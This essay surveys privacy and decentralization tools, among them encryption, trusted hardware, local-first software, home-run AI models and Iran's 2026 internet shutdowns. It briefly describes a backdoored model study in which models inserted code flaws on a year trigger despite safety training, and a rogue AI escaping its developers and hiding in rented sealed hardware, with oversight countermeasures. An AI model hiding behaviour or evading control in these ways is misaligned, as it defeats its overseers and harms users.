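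The company can multiply 308 by 508 without knowing what they stand for. Dividing the result, 156,464, by 101 leaves a remainder of 15, which is odd, so the user reads it as 1, the correct answer to 1 × 1. But the remainders grow with each multiplication. If the company multiplies 308 by itself twice, the remainder should be 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Because that is more than 101, the user instead gets a remainder of 24, which is even, and reads it as 0 instead of 1. Real schemes have to reduce this growing noise repeatedly, which takes most of the computation.

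*THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2024) reports that BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters, took 10 minutes to process 128 tokens, or about a hundred words, under homomorphic encryption. Without encryption, the same work takes a few thousandths of a second. Homomorphic encryption is already practical for much smaller jobs, and Apple uses it to check whether an incoming call is spam without learning the number.

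| Method | Hides the question from the host | Shows which program ran | Published speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Yes, while the hardware holds | Yes, on the chip maker's word | Usually less than 7% slower | Physical access to the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | No | Yes, by mathematical proof | Up to 15 minutes a pass, 13 billion parameters | The host reads everything |
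| Fully homomorphic encryption | Yes, by mathematics | No | 10 minutes for 128 tokens, 110 million parameters | Far too slow for large models |

Better methods and chips have probably improved on the two slow results since 2024, but the methods would have to become hundreds or thousands of times faster before people could use them for ordinary conversations with the best models. For the next few years, using a large remote AI privately will therefore mostly require trusted hardware. Only a handful of companies supply that hardware, which is an uncomfortable dependence for a program meant to spread power. Trusted hardware is still better than a written privacy policy, which a company can break without tampering with any machine.

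### Could AI break the mathematics?

All of these tools except trusted hardware depend almost entirely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and even trusted hardware needs encryption to receive the question. On October 8, 2026, Buterin warned that AI might find shortcuts to solving such problems, and he was especially worried about lattice-based cryptography (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the hard problem is to find the one nearest to a given spot when the grid has hundreds of dimensions.

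The timing is awkward because engineers are moving toward lattices to protect against another threat, quantum computers. A large quantum computer could find the secret behind a public number such as Amina's 13, even at full size. In 2019, researchers estimated that breaking a common type of encryption key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2025, better methods had cut the estimate to under one million, still far more than any existing machine had. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first quantum-resistant standards in 2024 and plans to stop approving the vulnerable methods after 2035. Its main new standards for agreeing on keys and for signatures both use lattices, as does most homomorphic encryption.

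Buterin was warning about weaknesses that nobody has found yet, and there is a precedent for these. In 2022, two mathematicians used a 1997 theorem that cryptographers had overlooked to break SIKE, a promising quantum-resistant scheme, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. An AI that knows the whole mathematical literature might be very good at making such connections. Lattices have withstood much more study than SIKE had. In April 2024, a researcher claimed to have found a fast quantum attack on them, but other experts found a fatal error in it within about a week.

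There may also be no shortcut for even a superintelligent AI to find, but nobody has proved this for any of the encryption methods in common use. Buterin hopes that AI will become good enough at mathematics to verify whole programs, so he has to take seriously that it may become good enough to attack the encryption inside them.

Developers can prepare without knowing which encryption method will fail. Signal and Apple's iMessage already combine an older method with a lattice-based one, so an attacker has to break both. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing within 20 years, the chance of both failing would be 1%. The true risk is probably higher, because an AI that broke one might well break the other.

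A more cautious alternative for signatures relies only on hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly and have little mathematical structure to exploit. But the smallest standard version takes up 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical signature today, which is a real drawback for a blockchain that stores millions of them. Buterin advised developers to reduce their reliance on vulnerable methods, but warned cryptocurrency owners against rushing to move their money. The warning is sensible, since a hurried transfer to the wrong address is a more immediate danger than an attack nobody has discovered.

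Replacing message encryption is more urgent than replacing signatures in one respect. A bank can replace a broken signature method and carry on, but nobody can re-encrypt the copy of a message that a spy agency has already recorded. If a dissident's messages must stay secret for 20 years, and her app takes five years to adopt a better method, the old method must stay unbroken for 25 years. People who expect a hostile government to store their messages and decrypt them years later should therefore switch first.

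### Criminals, plotters and rogue AI

One objection to these tools is that they also protect people who mean harm, and encryption does hide some crimes. The American center that collects reports of child abuse material received 20.5 million in 2024, down from 36.2 million the year before. Much of the drop came from grouping related reports, but the adjusted count was still only 29.2 million incidents, and the center attributed part of the decline to the spread of encryption. Offenders needed no technical skill to benefit, because Meta had made encryption the default on Messenger.

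Police can still use everything that encryption leaves exposed, including metadata, seized phones, informants and the other person in the conversation. In 2020, French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with drug traffickers, and by mid-2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests. It was not narrowly targeted, since the police collected messages from tens of thousands of users at once, but it did not make anyone else's phone less secure.

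Such methods take effort, which limits how many people the police can watch. Defenders of encryption see that limit as a benefit, but it harms children whose abusers are never caught. Weakening encryption for everyone would catch careless offenders, at least for a while, but careful ones could install free encryption programs that have been public for decades. The messages that stayed readable would mostly belong to people who had never had a reason to hide anything, including people who later become dissidents.

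People who hold power can abuse privacy more seriously. A few officials planning to ignore an election, or executives hiding what their company's AI can do, would also use Signal. The officials who discussed Yemen on Signal had set some of their messages to delete themselves, although American law requires the government to keep its records. A society can hold powerful people to different rules without scanning anyone's phone. It can protect employees who report wrongdoing, require officials to use systems that archive their messages, and make companies prove which AI model they are running. These measures won't expose plotters who are willing to break the rules, but a broken rule gives their colleagues a clear sign that something is wrong.

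Rogue AI is the hardest case, because a sealed processor that hides a journalist's questions from a data center could also hide an AI system that had escaped its developers and rented the machine with stolen money. The data center's operator could still see how much computing power a customer was using, and could turn off a machine it could not read. The operator could also refuse to rent out large numbers of sealed processors without proof that they were running an approved monitoring program alongside the customer's. A rule based on size could catch a rogue AI without exposing a person asking private questions, because the person needs only a small share of one machine, while an AI trying to copy itself widely or train a successor would need thousands.

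Banning private communication would do less to stop such a system, because an AI that can write software can write its own encryption. A scanner on every phone would also add a surveillance system of the kind Buterin fears an AI could take over.

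## Software and AI that people run themselves

People who do more of their work on their own devices have less private information to protect on other people's computers. To work this way, they need software that lets them work with others without relying on a company's server, and AI models small enough to run at home.

### Keeping the main copy on one's own device

Most online office software keeps the main copy of a document on the company's server, and the user's browser holds only a temporary copy. Local-first software keeps the main copy on the user's own devices and works without a server. A server can still store a spare copy or pass changes between devices that aren't online at the same time.

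*Local-first software* (Kleppmann, Wiggins and colleagues, 2019) sets out seven ideals. Software should respond at once, without waiting for a remote server, and should work offline and on all of a person's devices. Several people should be able to edit a document together as easily as in Google Docs. Documents should stay usable after the company that made the software has gone, be private by default, and remain under the user's ultimate control.

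In October 2017, Google Docs locked several users out of their own documents because an automated system had wrongly flagged the documents as abusive. A company cannot do this to a document whose main copy is on the user's laptop. A server that holds everyone's files also attracts hackers, whereas a local-first program can encrypt the copy it keeps on a server so that the server's owner cannot read it. But users of local-first programs have to look after their own backups, and a thief or police officer who takes an unlocked laptop gets everything on it.

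### How separate copies merge

Older programs also kept files on people's own computers, but if two people edited the same file, somebody had to compare the versions by hand. Kleppmann and colleagues recommend conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), which computer scientists developed in 2011. CRDTs store data in a way that lets a program combine separately edited copies automatically.

A shared counter is one of the simplest examples. Suppose two volunteers, A and B, collect signatures for a petition where there is no phone signal. Each phone stores a count for each volunteer. A has collected 3 and last heard that B had 1. B has collected 4 and last heard that A had 2. When the phones connect, each keeps the larger count for each volunteer, so both now have 3 for A and 4 for B, a total of 7.

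| | A's signatures | B's signatures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's phone before merging | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B's phone before merging | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Both phones after merging | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Adding the two old totals would have given 10, counting three signatures twice. Taking the larger number works because only A's phone can raise A's number, so a larger number is always a newer one. The phones get the same result whichever sends its numbers first, even if a message arrives twice. More volunteers could join with a column each, and their phones could connect in any order.

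If someone withdraws a signature, A's phone can't lower its number to 2, because the next merge might bring back an old 3. The phone has to count withdrawals separately and subtract them from the total. Similar methods work for lists and text. If one person adds a task to a shared list while another marks an old task as done, the merged list includes both changes.

Software that merges people's changes cannot decide which change they should want. If one organizer moves a meeting to six o'clock while another moves it to seven, the program can keep both times and ask, or pick one by a fixed rule, but it can't determine when people will come. It also can't enforce a limit that depends on everyone's actions. Two volunteers working offline might each promise the last food parcel to a different family, and the merged record would show one parcel fewer than they had promised. To prevent this, they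 would have to contact each other before promising a parcel, or divide the parcels between them in advance.

Shared documents are even harder to control. Kleppmann and colleagues point out that nobody can delete a file from another person's computer, so it is unclear what it means to stop sharing with someone. For example, a campaign group that discovers an informer can stop sending him updates, but he keeps what he has already received.

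The essay's evidence comes from three prototypes, which a five-person team used and tested with about ten outsiders. The prototypes worked well offline, and conflicts were rare, partly because people who write together tend to agree on who will edit what. The test was informal and the participants got along, so it is weak evidence about documents edited by rivals. The prototypes also slowed down as they accumulated old edits, which they had to keep in case somebody reconnected months later.

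By 2026, these tools had succeeded mainly in niches. Most programmers use Git to combine changes to code, and Kleppmann and colleagues consider it perhaps the closest thing to true local-first software. Some note-taking apps, such as Obsidian, store notes as ordinary files on the user's device. But offices and schools still mostly use Google's and Microsoft's online services for shared documents. According to *Local-first software* on Kris Yotam's wiki, some products that call themselves local-first still rely on central servers to log people in, back up their work or synchronize it. Kleppmann said in 2024 that the seven ideals were better understood as a gradient than as a checklist. A useful test of any such product is whether it would keep working if its maker shut down all its servers.

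Local-first software might have helped the strikers at Boston University less than one would expect. A teacher who kept her grades only on her own laptop could have withheld them, but once she shared the file with the university, it would have had its own complete copy. Local-first software protects everyone's access to shared work, including an employer's, so it does more to help people leave than to help them withhold their work.

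### Why a loyal adviser matters

An AI adviser could help people deal with better-informed companies or officials. Suppose an insurer offers a homeowner $3,200 for storm damage. Her adviser could read the 60-page policy, find that it also covers a hotel while the roof is open, and draft a letter asking for $5,000. If the insurer paid the company that ran the adviser, she could not be sure the adviser would mention the hotel coverage.

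The same adviser could provide the defense against persuasion that Buterin hopes for, by warning her that a friendly message was an advertisement or that a caller's story resembled a known fraud. To do this well, it would need access to her letters, finances and perhaps private worries, which is a good reason to run it at home. However, better advice would not restore bargaining power that people had lost as workers.

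Running a model at home gives its user control over it, but doesn't guarantee that it will serve the user's interests. The maker can't alter a downloaded copy, but has already decided how to train the model. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, the model avoided many questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive, or gave the official answers. Because the weights were open, the American company Perplexity could retrain the model to answer such questions, and published its version the next month.

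A hidden bias would be harder to fix. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A user who tested such a model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would not have found the flaws.

Manipulators can also practice on an open model. An advertiser could download the homeowner's adviser and try thousands of sales pitches on it until one persuaded it to recommend a bad product. According to Coinspeaker (2026), Buterin accepts that open models can invite attacks and recommends running models locally together with cryptographic proofs. But a proof that the right model gave an answer does not rule out that someone tricked the model. Checking with a second, unrelated model, much as Naam proposes for AI developers, would help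 more.

Buterin also imagines AI agents that pay one another, post security deposits and settle disputes without a central company. The homeowner's adviser could then hire a specialist to estimate the cost of her roof, and the specialist could lose a deposit if the estimate was dishonest. Such a system would suit people who can afford specialists, and it would still need a fair way to decide who was dishonest.

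### What it takes to run a model at home

Memory is usually the main obstacle to running an AI model on one's own computer. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a conference organizer for software developers, a speaker said he ran Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a single RTX 3090 graphics card from 2020. The card has 24 gigabytes (GB) of memory, but the model would need 54 GB at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts this to 13.5 GB, usually with a small loss of quality, and leaves about 10 GB for the conversation.

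Memory speed limits how fast the model can answer, because the computer has to read all the weights once for each token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. The AI bench's *Dual RTX 5090*, an anonymous buyer's guide, gives the memory speed of the newer RTX 5090 as 1,792 GB a second. Dividing that by the 13.5 GB of weights gives at most about 130 tokens, or 100 words, a second. Real speeds are lower, but still much faster than anyone reads.

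The card is also the largest expense. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, put the price of an RTX 5090 at just under $2,500 in August 2025, and it may cost more now. If the rest of the computer costs $1,000 and everything lasts four years, the hardware comes to about $73 a month. The buyer's guide gives a power draw of 1,500 watts for a computer with two such cards, so one with a single card might use about 750 watts. At two hours a day, that is 45 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs about $8 at 18 cents each.

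The total of $81 a month is about four times the $20 that a standard chatbot subscription has typically cost. A family of four would rarely all need the computer at once, so they could share it for about the price of four subscriptions. Someone who already owns a gaming computer would pay for little more than electricity. But many people couldn't afford the computer, and the smaller models that run on an ordinary laptop or phone are less capable.

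The best open-weight models are far too large for this computer. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, they take up 500 GB, which would require 16 RTX 5090 cards costing $40,000 in total. Many large models run faster by using only a fraction of their parameters for each token, but the computer still has to keep all the parameters in memory. A union or a public library could buy a machine with enough memory for its members to share. The members would have to trust whoever ran it, but they would at least have a say in choosing that person.

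### How far open models trail the frontier

An AI adviser that someone runs at home may have to deal with a company's much stronger AI, so its usefulness depends partly on how far behind that AI it is. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of 8 points on this score, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This was a lag of four months, slightly longer than the three-month average that Epoch AI had found for 2023 to October 2025.

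The four-month figure is based on a lenient standard. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is clearly better, allowing for measurement error. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. The range of plausible scores for each is about 11 points wide, so Kimi might count as having caught up. If open models had to score higher than the closed model, the average lag would be six months.

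The true gap could be larger still. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers focus on improving their results on public ones. AI companies also keep some of their most capable models to themselves, and Epoch AI can only score models with enough public results.

Results on hacking are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before the large advances of Mythos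 Preview and GPT-5.5. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months.

Models that fit on one gaming graphics card lag further. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that they matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. One Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters, released that July, scored 53 on a general index, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1, which was almost eight months older. It still scored lower than o1 on a difficult science test, 71% to 75%. Small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests, so Epoch AI expects the lag in everyday use to be somewhat longer.

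A 2026 forecast is less optimistic. The developer Ahmad Osman expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to fit on a single RTX 5090 in late 2027, which he calls a conservative estimate (AI Engineer, 2026). On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026, so a home computer would reach that level nearly two years after the frontier did. Both estimates could be right for different kinds of work, because a small model may answer exam questions well and still fail at long tasks.

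If the length of software task that AI can complete doubles every four months, as AISI has estimated, a model four months behind the frontier can complete tasks half as long, and a model a year behind can complete tasks only an eighth as long. This gap might hardly matter when checking an insurance policy, which both models can do, but it could matter a great deal when defending a computer against a prolonged attack. The debate between Kokotajlo and Davidson showed that how much a lag matters also depends on what each side has to build.

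A short lag also has risks for citizens, because criminals can download the same models and defenders get less time to prepare. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser that Firefox's developers had fixed in published code but not yet in users' copies. It made working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* presents both sides of this dispute. Clem Delangue is the chief executive of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. He argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. This objection is strongest for organizations slow to install software fixes. It is weaker for a homeowner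 who wants advice, since a model can be good at reading contracts without being good at writing attacks.

### A short lag and an enormous difference in computing power

Even if open models caught up completely, a large company could run millions of copies where a household could run one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, expressed as a number of Nvidia H100s, a common data center chip. The last column is based on the manufacturer's figures, by which an RTX 5090 can do about 42% as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100.

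| Developer | Best estimate, in H100s | Likely range, in H100s | Equivalent number of RTX 5090 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 4.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3.8 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.8 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.4 million |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.5 million |

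OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to December 2025. Relative to a household that kept the same graphics card, it therefore also grew about 17-fold. Downloading a better model every few months would not have changed that ratio. The growth continues, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months.

How much a company's advantage in computing power hurts an individual depends on whether the company targets everyone at once or only her. Suppose a company with OpenAI's resources used 1% of its computing power to persuade 10 million people to buy something. It would have less than 1/200 of the power of one RTX 5090 for each person, so an AI adviser running on one at home could use far more computing power to examine the message than the company used to write it. But if the company wanted to discredit one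 journalist, it could use 100 H100s, less than 0.01% of its total, and have about 240 times the power of her RTX 5090.

Home AI is therefore a better defense against mass manipulation than against a determined attack on one person. Even against mass manipulation, it is somewhat weaker than this comparison suggests, because a company can develop one very effective message and send it to everyone.

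Households together have a lot of computing power. Ten million RTX 5090 cards would have more than twice the capacity of OpenAI's fleet in December 2025. Each card could run a model that protects its owner, independently of the others. But training a frontier model requires chips to exchange data constantly, and home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data center. The households would therefore still depend on someone else to build their next model.

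People who run their own AI could rent more computing power when they needed it. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together use probably less than half of the world's AI computing power. But large companies own most of the rest. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A person can rent from one of these companies and use a sealed processor to hide her questions from it, but the company can still refuse to serve her or raise its price.

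### Who could cut off the supply

Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can afford to give one away. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's 2026 data come mostly from a few Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Any of them could charge for its next model, or the Chinese government could forbid the release. Some companies already withhold their best models. Alibaba lets people download smaller Qwen models but offers the larger Qwen 3.6 Plus only as an online service. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 but not those of Muse Spark, its flagship model of April 2026.

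Existing copies of open models would keep working if new releases stopped, but they would soon fall behind. After a year, a four-month lag would grow to 16 months. If the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubled every four months, they could then complete tasks 16 times as long as the best open model could, instead of twice as long. An old model could still translate letters and explain contracts, but it would be much less useful against new kinds of fraud or hacking.

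Closed developers might also be able to slow down open ones. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at developing attacks. If open developers rely heavily on distillation, a company that keeps its best model private also prevents them from training on that model's answers.

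Public money could make the supply of open models more reliable. In September 2025, Swiss universities and the national computing center published Apertus, a model with open weights and training data. If a government funded such models every year, its citizens would still get new ones if Alibaba stopped releasing its own, but they would rely on the government to keep paying. Apertus was also well behind the most capable models when it came out, and catching up would cost far more than a typical university project.

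Everyone who runs AI at home also depends on chip makers. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, and Nvidia also designs the gaming cards popular for running models at home. People can use a card they already own without anyone's permission. That could change if governments required consumer chips to check in regularly, so it matters for home AI that Buterin exempts consumer devices from his proposed pause.

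Export controls show that such restrictions can work, but only partly. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI has found a pattern in trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggling through Malaysia. Few households could pay smugglers' prices, though a large company may be able to.

On phones, Apple and Google decide which software is easy to install. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, from its store after the US Justice Department demanded it. Most iPhone owners had no other practical way to install it. Android has long allowed people to install apps from outside Google's store, but in August 2025 Google announced that the developers of those apps would have to verify their identity first, starting in four countries in September 2026. After criticism, Google said experienced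 users would still be able to install apps from unverified developers.

An operating system can also see what is on the screen, so its maker could undermine a private adviser without changing the model. A desktop computer with a free operating system such as Linux avoids both problems, because its owner can install any program and outsiders can inspect the code. But it takes more skill to set up, and hundreds of millions of people have a phone but no computer.

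## Communications and electricity that survive a shutdown

People who run their own software and AI still need electricity and a way to reach others, and a government can often cut off both. Iran's 2026 internet shutdowns severely tested what Buterin calls sanctuary technologies, because the government was willing to disconnect almost the entire country for months.

### What Iran switched off

Protests against the Iranian government began in late December 2025 and grew sharply on January 8. That evening, the authorities cut off access to the global internet. According to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026), they also shut down text messaging, mobile and landline phone service, and the domestic network that Iran had spent over a decade building to keep local services running without outside connections. Broader access returned in the last week of January.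 A second shutdown began on March 1, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted 86 days.

Nearly all of Iran's foreign traffic passes through a gateway run by one state company. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the gateway kept announcing more than 80% of Iran's internet addresses to the world while silently discarding the traffic. The number of Iranian computers visible from abroad fell by about 98% in January and 99% in the spring. If each Iranian network had its own foreign connections, the government would have had to cut them off one by one.

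The second shutdown also hid the government's arrests and executions from many Iranians until they were back online. *Iranians back online after a government-imposed blackout* (Rezvani, 2026) reports that security forces arrested more than 6,000 people on vague treason and espionage charges, and that the state executed several dozen.

### Ways around the shutdown

Circumvention tools disguise internet traffic or send it through computers abroad, so that a censor cannot tell which site a person is visiting. They work well when a government blocks only some traffic. During a June 2025 shutdown, one such tool, Psiphon, still served 1.5 million Iranians, about a third of its usual number, according to Filterwatch (2025). In January 2026, hardly any traffic could leave Iran, and these tools almost entirely failed. In March, Psiphon fell from as many as 6 million daily users to fewer than 100,000,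 according to Malay Mail's *How information still flows despite Iran’s internet blackout* (2026).

Psiphon's *To Russians with Love* (2026) reports 9.5 million daily users on January 30, which it calls the peak of the restrictions. But some international traffic had returned several days earlier, so the figure shows how useful Psiphon is against heavy filtering, not against a full shutdown. About 200,000 Iranians abroad had volunteered spare phones and home connections as relays, which carried almost half of Psiphon's traffic into Iran. A censor would find it very hard to block so many home connections individually, but the relays still need a working line out of Iran.

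Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, bypasses the gateway. Its terminal, a small dish, exchanges data with a satellite, which passes it to the internet outside the country. Iranians had about 50,000 smuggled terminals, or one for every 1,800 people. Many owners shared their Wi-Fi with neighbors, and Filterwatch says this gave thousands of people access. Even at 20 people per terminal, Starlink would have reached only about 1% of the population.

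Iran's government tried to jam Starlink by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, report that users in some areas lost up to 80% of their data at times, while others noticed little or no effect. The Straits Times' *How Musk’s Starlink is helping Iranians pierce an internet blackout* reports that drones searched rooftops for dishes and that wartime prison sentences could reach 25 years. The black-market price of a terminal rose from about $1,000 to more than $5,000, according to DW. In October 2026, the head of Iran's National Cyberspace Center claimed that the January effort against Starlink had been a complete success, according to InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026). The uneven jamming makes this claim doubtful, and the government has an interest in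 discouraging buyers.

Receiving a broadcast is safer than using a dish that transmits. The Toosheh service sends files over a satellite television channel. Viewers record the channel onto a USB stick, then open the files with an app and copy them for friends. Their equipment sends nothing back, so the government cannot trace them by radio. Toosheh's makers estimate that it had about three million active users in 2025, and somewhere from thousands to hundreds of thousands since January. Viewers can't use Toosheh to report what they have seen.

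Filterwatch also describes a messaging app that ran on servers inside Iran and reached hundreds of thousands of people. It relied on the parts of the domestic network that were working, so the authorities could have stopped it by shutting those down. The tools that reached the most people therefore either needed the state's own network or carried information in only one direction.

### Why the government reconnected people

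Iran's chamber of commerce estimated that the spring shutdown cost about $30 million a day. Experts who spoke to the American broadcaster NPR believe this is ultimately why the government restored access. If so, Iranians got their connection back partly because the economy depended on their being online, which is a form of labor leverage, even though nobody had organized a strike.

The government has been finding ways to reduce the economic cost of a shutdown. Officials and loyalists have "white" SIM cards with unrestricted access, and some merchants can get a connection if they verify their identity in person and sign a pledge not to misuse it. A government that can reconnect only the people it needs can keep everyone else offline for longer, and this kind of selective shutdown costs less when the economy needs fewer people online.

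Reconnection was also incomplete, and a phone that showed a connection could still be almost useless. WXXI News' *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that by late May, the share of devices able to connect had recovered to 86% of its earlier level, but traffic to only about 40%. Filterwatch's *Network monitoring May 2026 new hybrid model of internet shutdowns in Iran* (2026) found that traffic per device was the lowest on record.

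### Passing a message from phone to phone

In mesh messaging, phones pass messages directly to one another, so they don't need a gateway or a satellite. Bitchat, an app released in 2025 by Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey, does this over short-range Bluetooth radio.

Suppose Amina wants to write to Ben, who is across a crowded square, out of her phone's range. Her phone gives the encrypted message an ID number and a counter set to 7, then broadcasts it. Each phone that receives the message for the first time lowers the counter by one and rebroadcasts the message. A phone that has already received a message with that ID ignores it, which keeps copies from circulating forever. The message spreads outward until it reaches Ben's phone, and the other phones stop repeating it when the counter reaches zero.

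If each phone has a range of 30 meters, seven hops cover at most 210 meters. A higher hop limit would carry messages farther, but every phone would have to repeat more of them. If 10,000 connected phones each sent one message a minute to the whole network, every phone would have to handle more than 160 messages a second.

A mesh also breaks up when too few people use it. Mathematicians have found that when points are scattered at random, a large connected network forms only if each point has about 4.5 others within range on average. Below that, the phones form small, separate groups. The table applies this threshold to Tehran, which has roughly 12,000 people per square kilometer.

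| Range of each phone | Phones needed per square kilometer | Share of Tehran's residents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 meters | 143 | 1% |
| 30 meters | 1,600 | 13% |
| 10 meters | 14,300 | More than everyone |

Walls and bodies absorb Bluetooth signals, so the range indoors may be closer to 10 meters. A protest is much easier to cover. With one person per square meter and a range of 30 meters, each phone would have about 28 others in range even if only one person in a hundred used the app. The Internet Society quotes a student at a protest in Delhi who used Bitchat after the mobile internet went down to exchange short messages with people nearby about where their friends and the police were. Phones can also store messages and pass them on as their owners move around, but a message might take hours to cross a city this way.

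Mesh messaging is also easy to jam, because Bluetooth uses very little power. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance, so a jammer 1,000 times as powerful as a phone is as strong from 316 meters away as the phone is from 10. Police could jam a square with one or two such devices, but covering all of Tehran would take thousands and would disrupt Wi-Fi as well. A mesh works best in a crowded square, which is also the easiest place to jam. Ugandan officials claimed to have blocked Bitchat before the January 2026 election, but according to Aceto and colleagues, the officials gave no technical details and nobody has confirmed the claim.

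There is little evidence of how many Iranians used a mesh network. Noghteha, an Iranian version of Bitchat, had more than 72,000 downloads between January 8 and 10. That shows strong demand, but people who were already offline could not have downloaded it from an app store. Researchers had found serious security flaws in Bitchat the previous summer, and Noghteha's code is secret, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it is safer. A protester who trusted either app with names or plans would have taken a considerable risk.

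### A foreign owner is still an owner

Starlink lets users bypass their government's internet gateway but makes them depend on SpaceX. In January, the company helped Iranians by letting them use the service for free, but it could as easily have cut them off.

SpaceX has limited Starlink service during the war in Ukraine. In February 2023, its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones, because it had never meant the service to be a weapon. Later that year, Musk confirmed that he had refused a request to activate Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. Aceto and colleagues also cite a July 2025 Reuters investigation, which reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown of the service in Ukraine as its army was retaking territory. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

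There is a case for Musk's caution, since a private company might reasonably refuse to take part in an attack on a nuclear power. But Ukraine's government could not overrule him, even though its army relied on his network. An Iranian household would have even less influence over the company.

A useful test of decentralization is how many independent parties would have to act together to cut someone off. One company can cut off a Starlink user, wherever that company has its headquarters. Psiphon's relays are more decentralized because they belong to about 200,000 volunteers, although one company still develops the software. A mesh network has no owner who can switch it off, but its range is short.

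Like Apple in Britain, Starlink is easier to pressure in countries where it has a legal business to lose. It has none in Iran but does have one in Brazil, where it first refused a 2024 Supreme Court order to block the social network X, then complied after the court had frozen its accounts.

A second satellite company would help, because users could switch if the first refused to serve them. France was considering sending Iranians terminals for Eutelsat, a European operator, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's internet blackout enters third week filtered access flickers back* (2026). The French state is Eutelsat's largest shareholder, so users who switched would be relying on a different foreign power. Having two suppliers would still protect users more than having one, provided they can afford the equipment and hide it.

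### Keeping the lights on

None of these tools works for long without electricity. Rooftop solar panels can supply it, but many systems switch off during a power cut, even in bright sunshine, so that they don't send electricity into lines that workers are repairing. To keep its power on, a home needs a battery for the night and an inverter (the device that converts the panels' current for household use) that can disconnect from the grid and run the house independently.

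Suppose a house has a full 5-kilowatt-hour battery at sunset. Two fans, some lights, a small refrigerator and an internet router might use 250 watts, so the battery would last 20 hours. Adding a Starlink dish that draws 75 watts would shorten this to about 15 hours. Adding a 1,000-watt air conditioner instead would shorten it to 4 hours. A careful family could live this way indefinitely in sunny weather, but several dark days in a row would leave it without power.

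A town can use shared batteries more efficiently than households can use separate ones, because households don't all need the most power at once. But the town must control its local wires, match supply to demand at every moment, and decide who goes without when the batteries run low. It might turn off air conditioners to keep the clinic and water pumps running. A shared system would make the town harder to threaten with a blackout, but residents would depend on whoever controlled the local power supply.

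### Pakistan's solar boom

Pakistan shows how quickly people can adopt solar power when they have good reason to. After the 2022 energy crisis brought high prices and shortages, households and businesses rushed to buy cheap Chinese panels. PV Tech's *Pakistan added 27GW of distributed solar in 2023-25 as consumers move off-grid* puts the total at 38 gigawatts.

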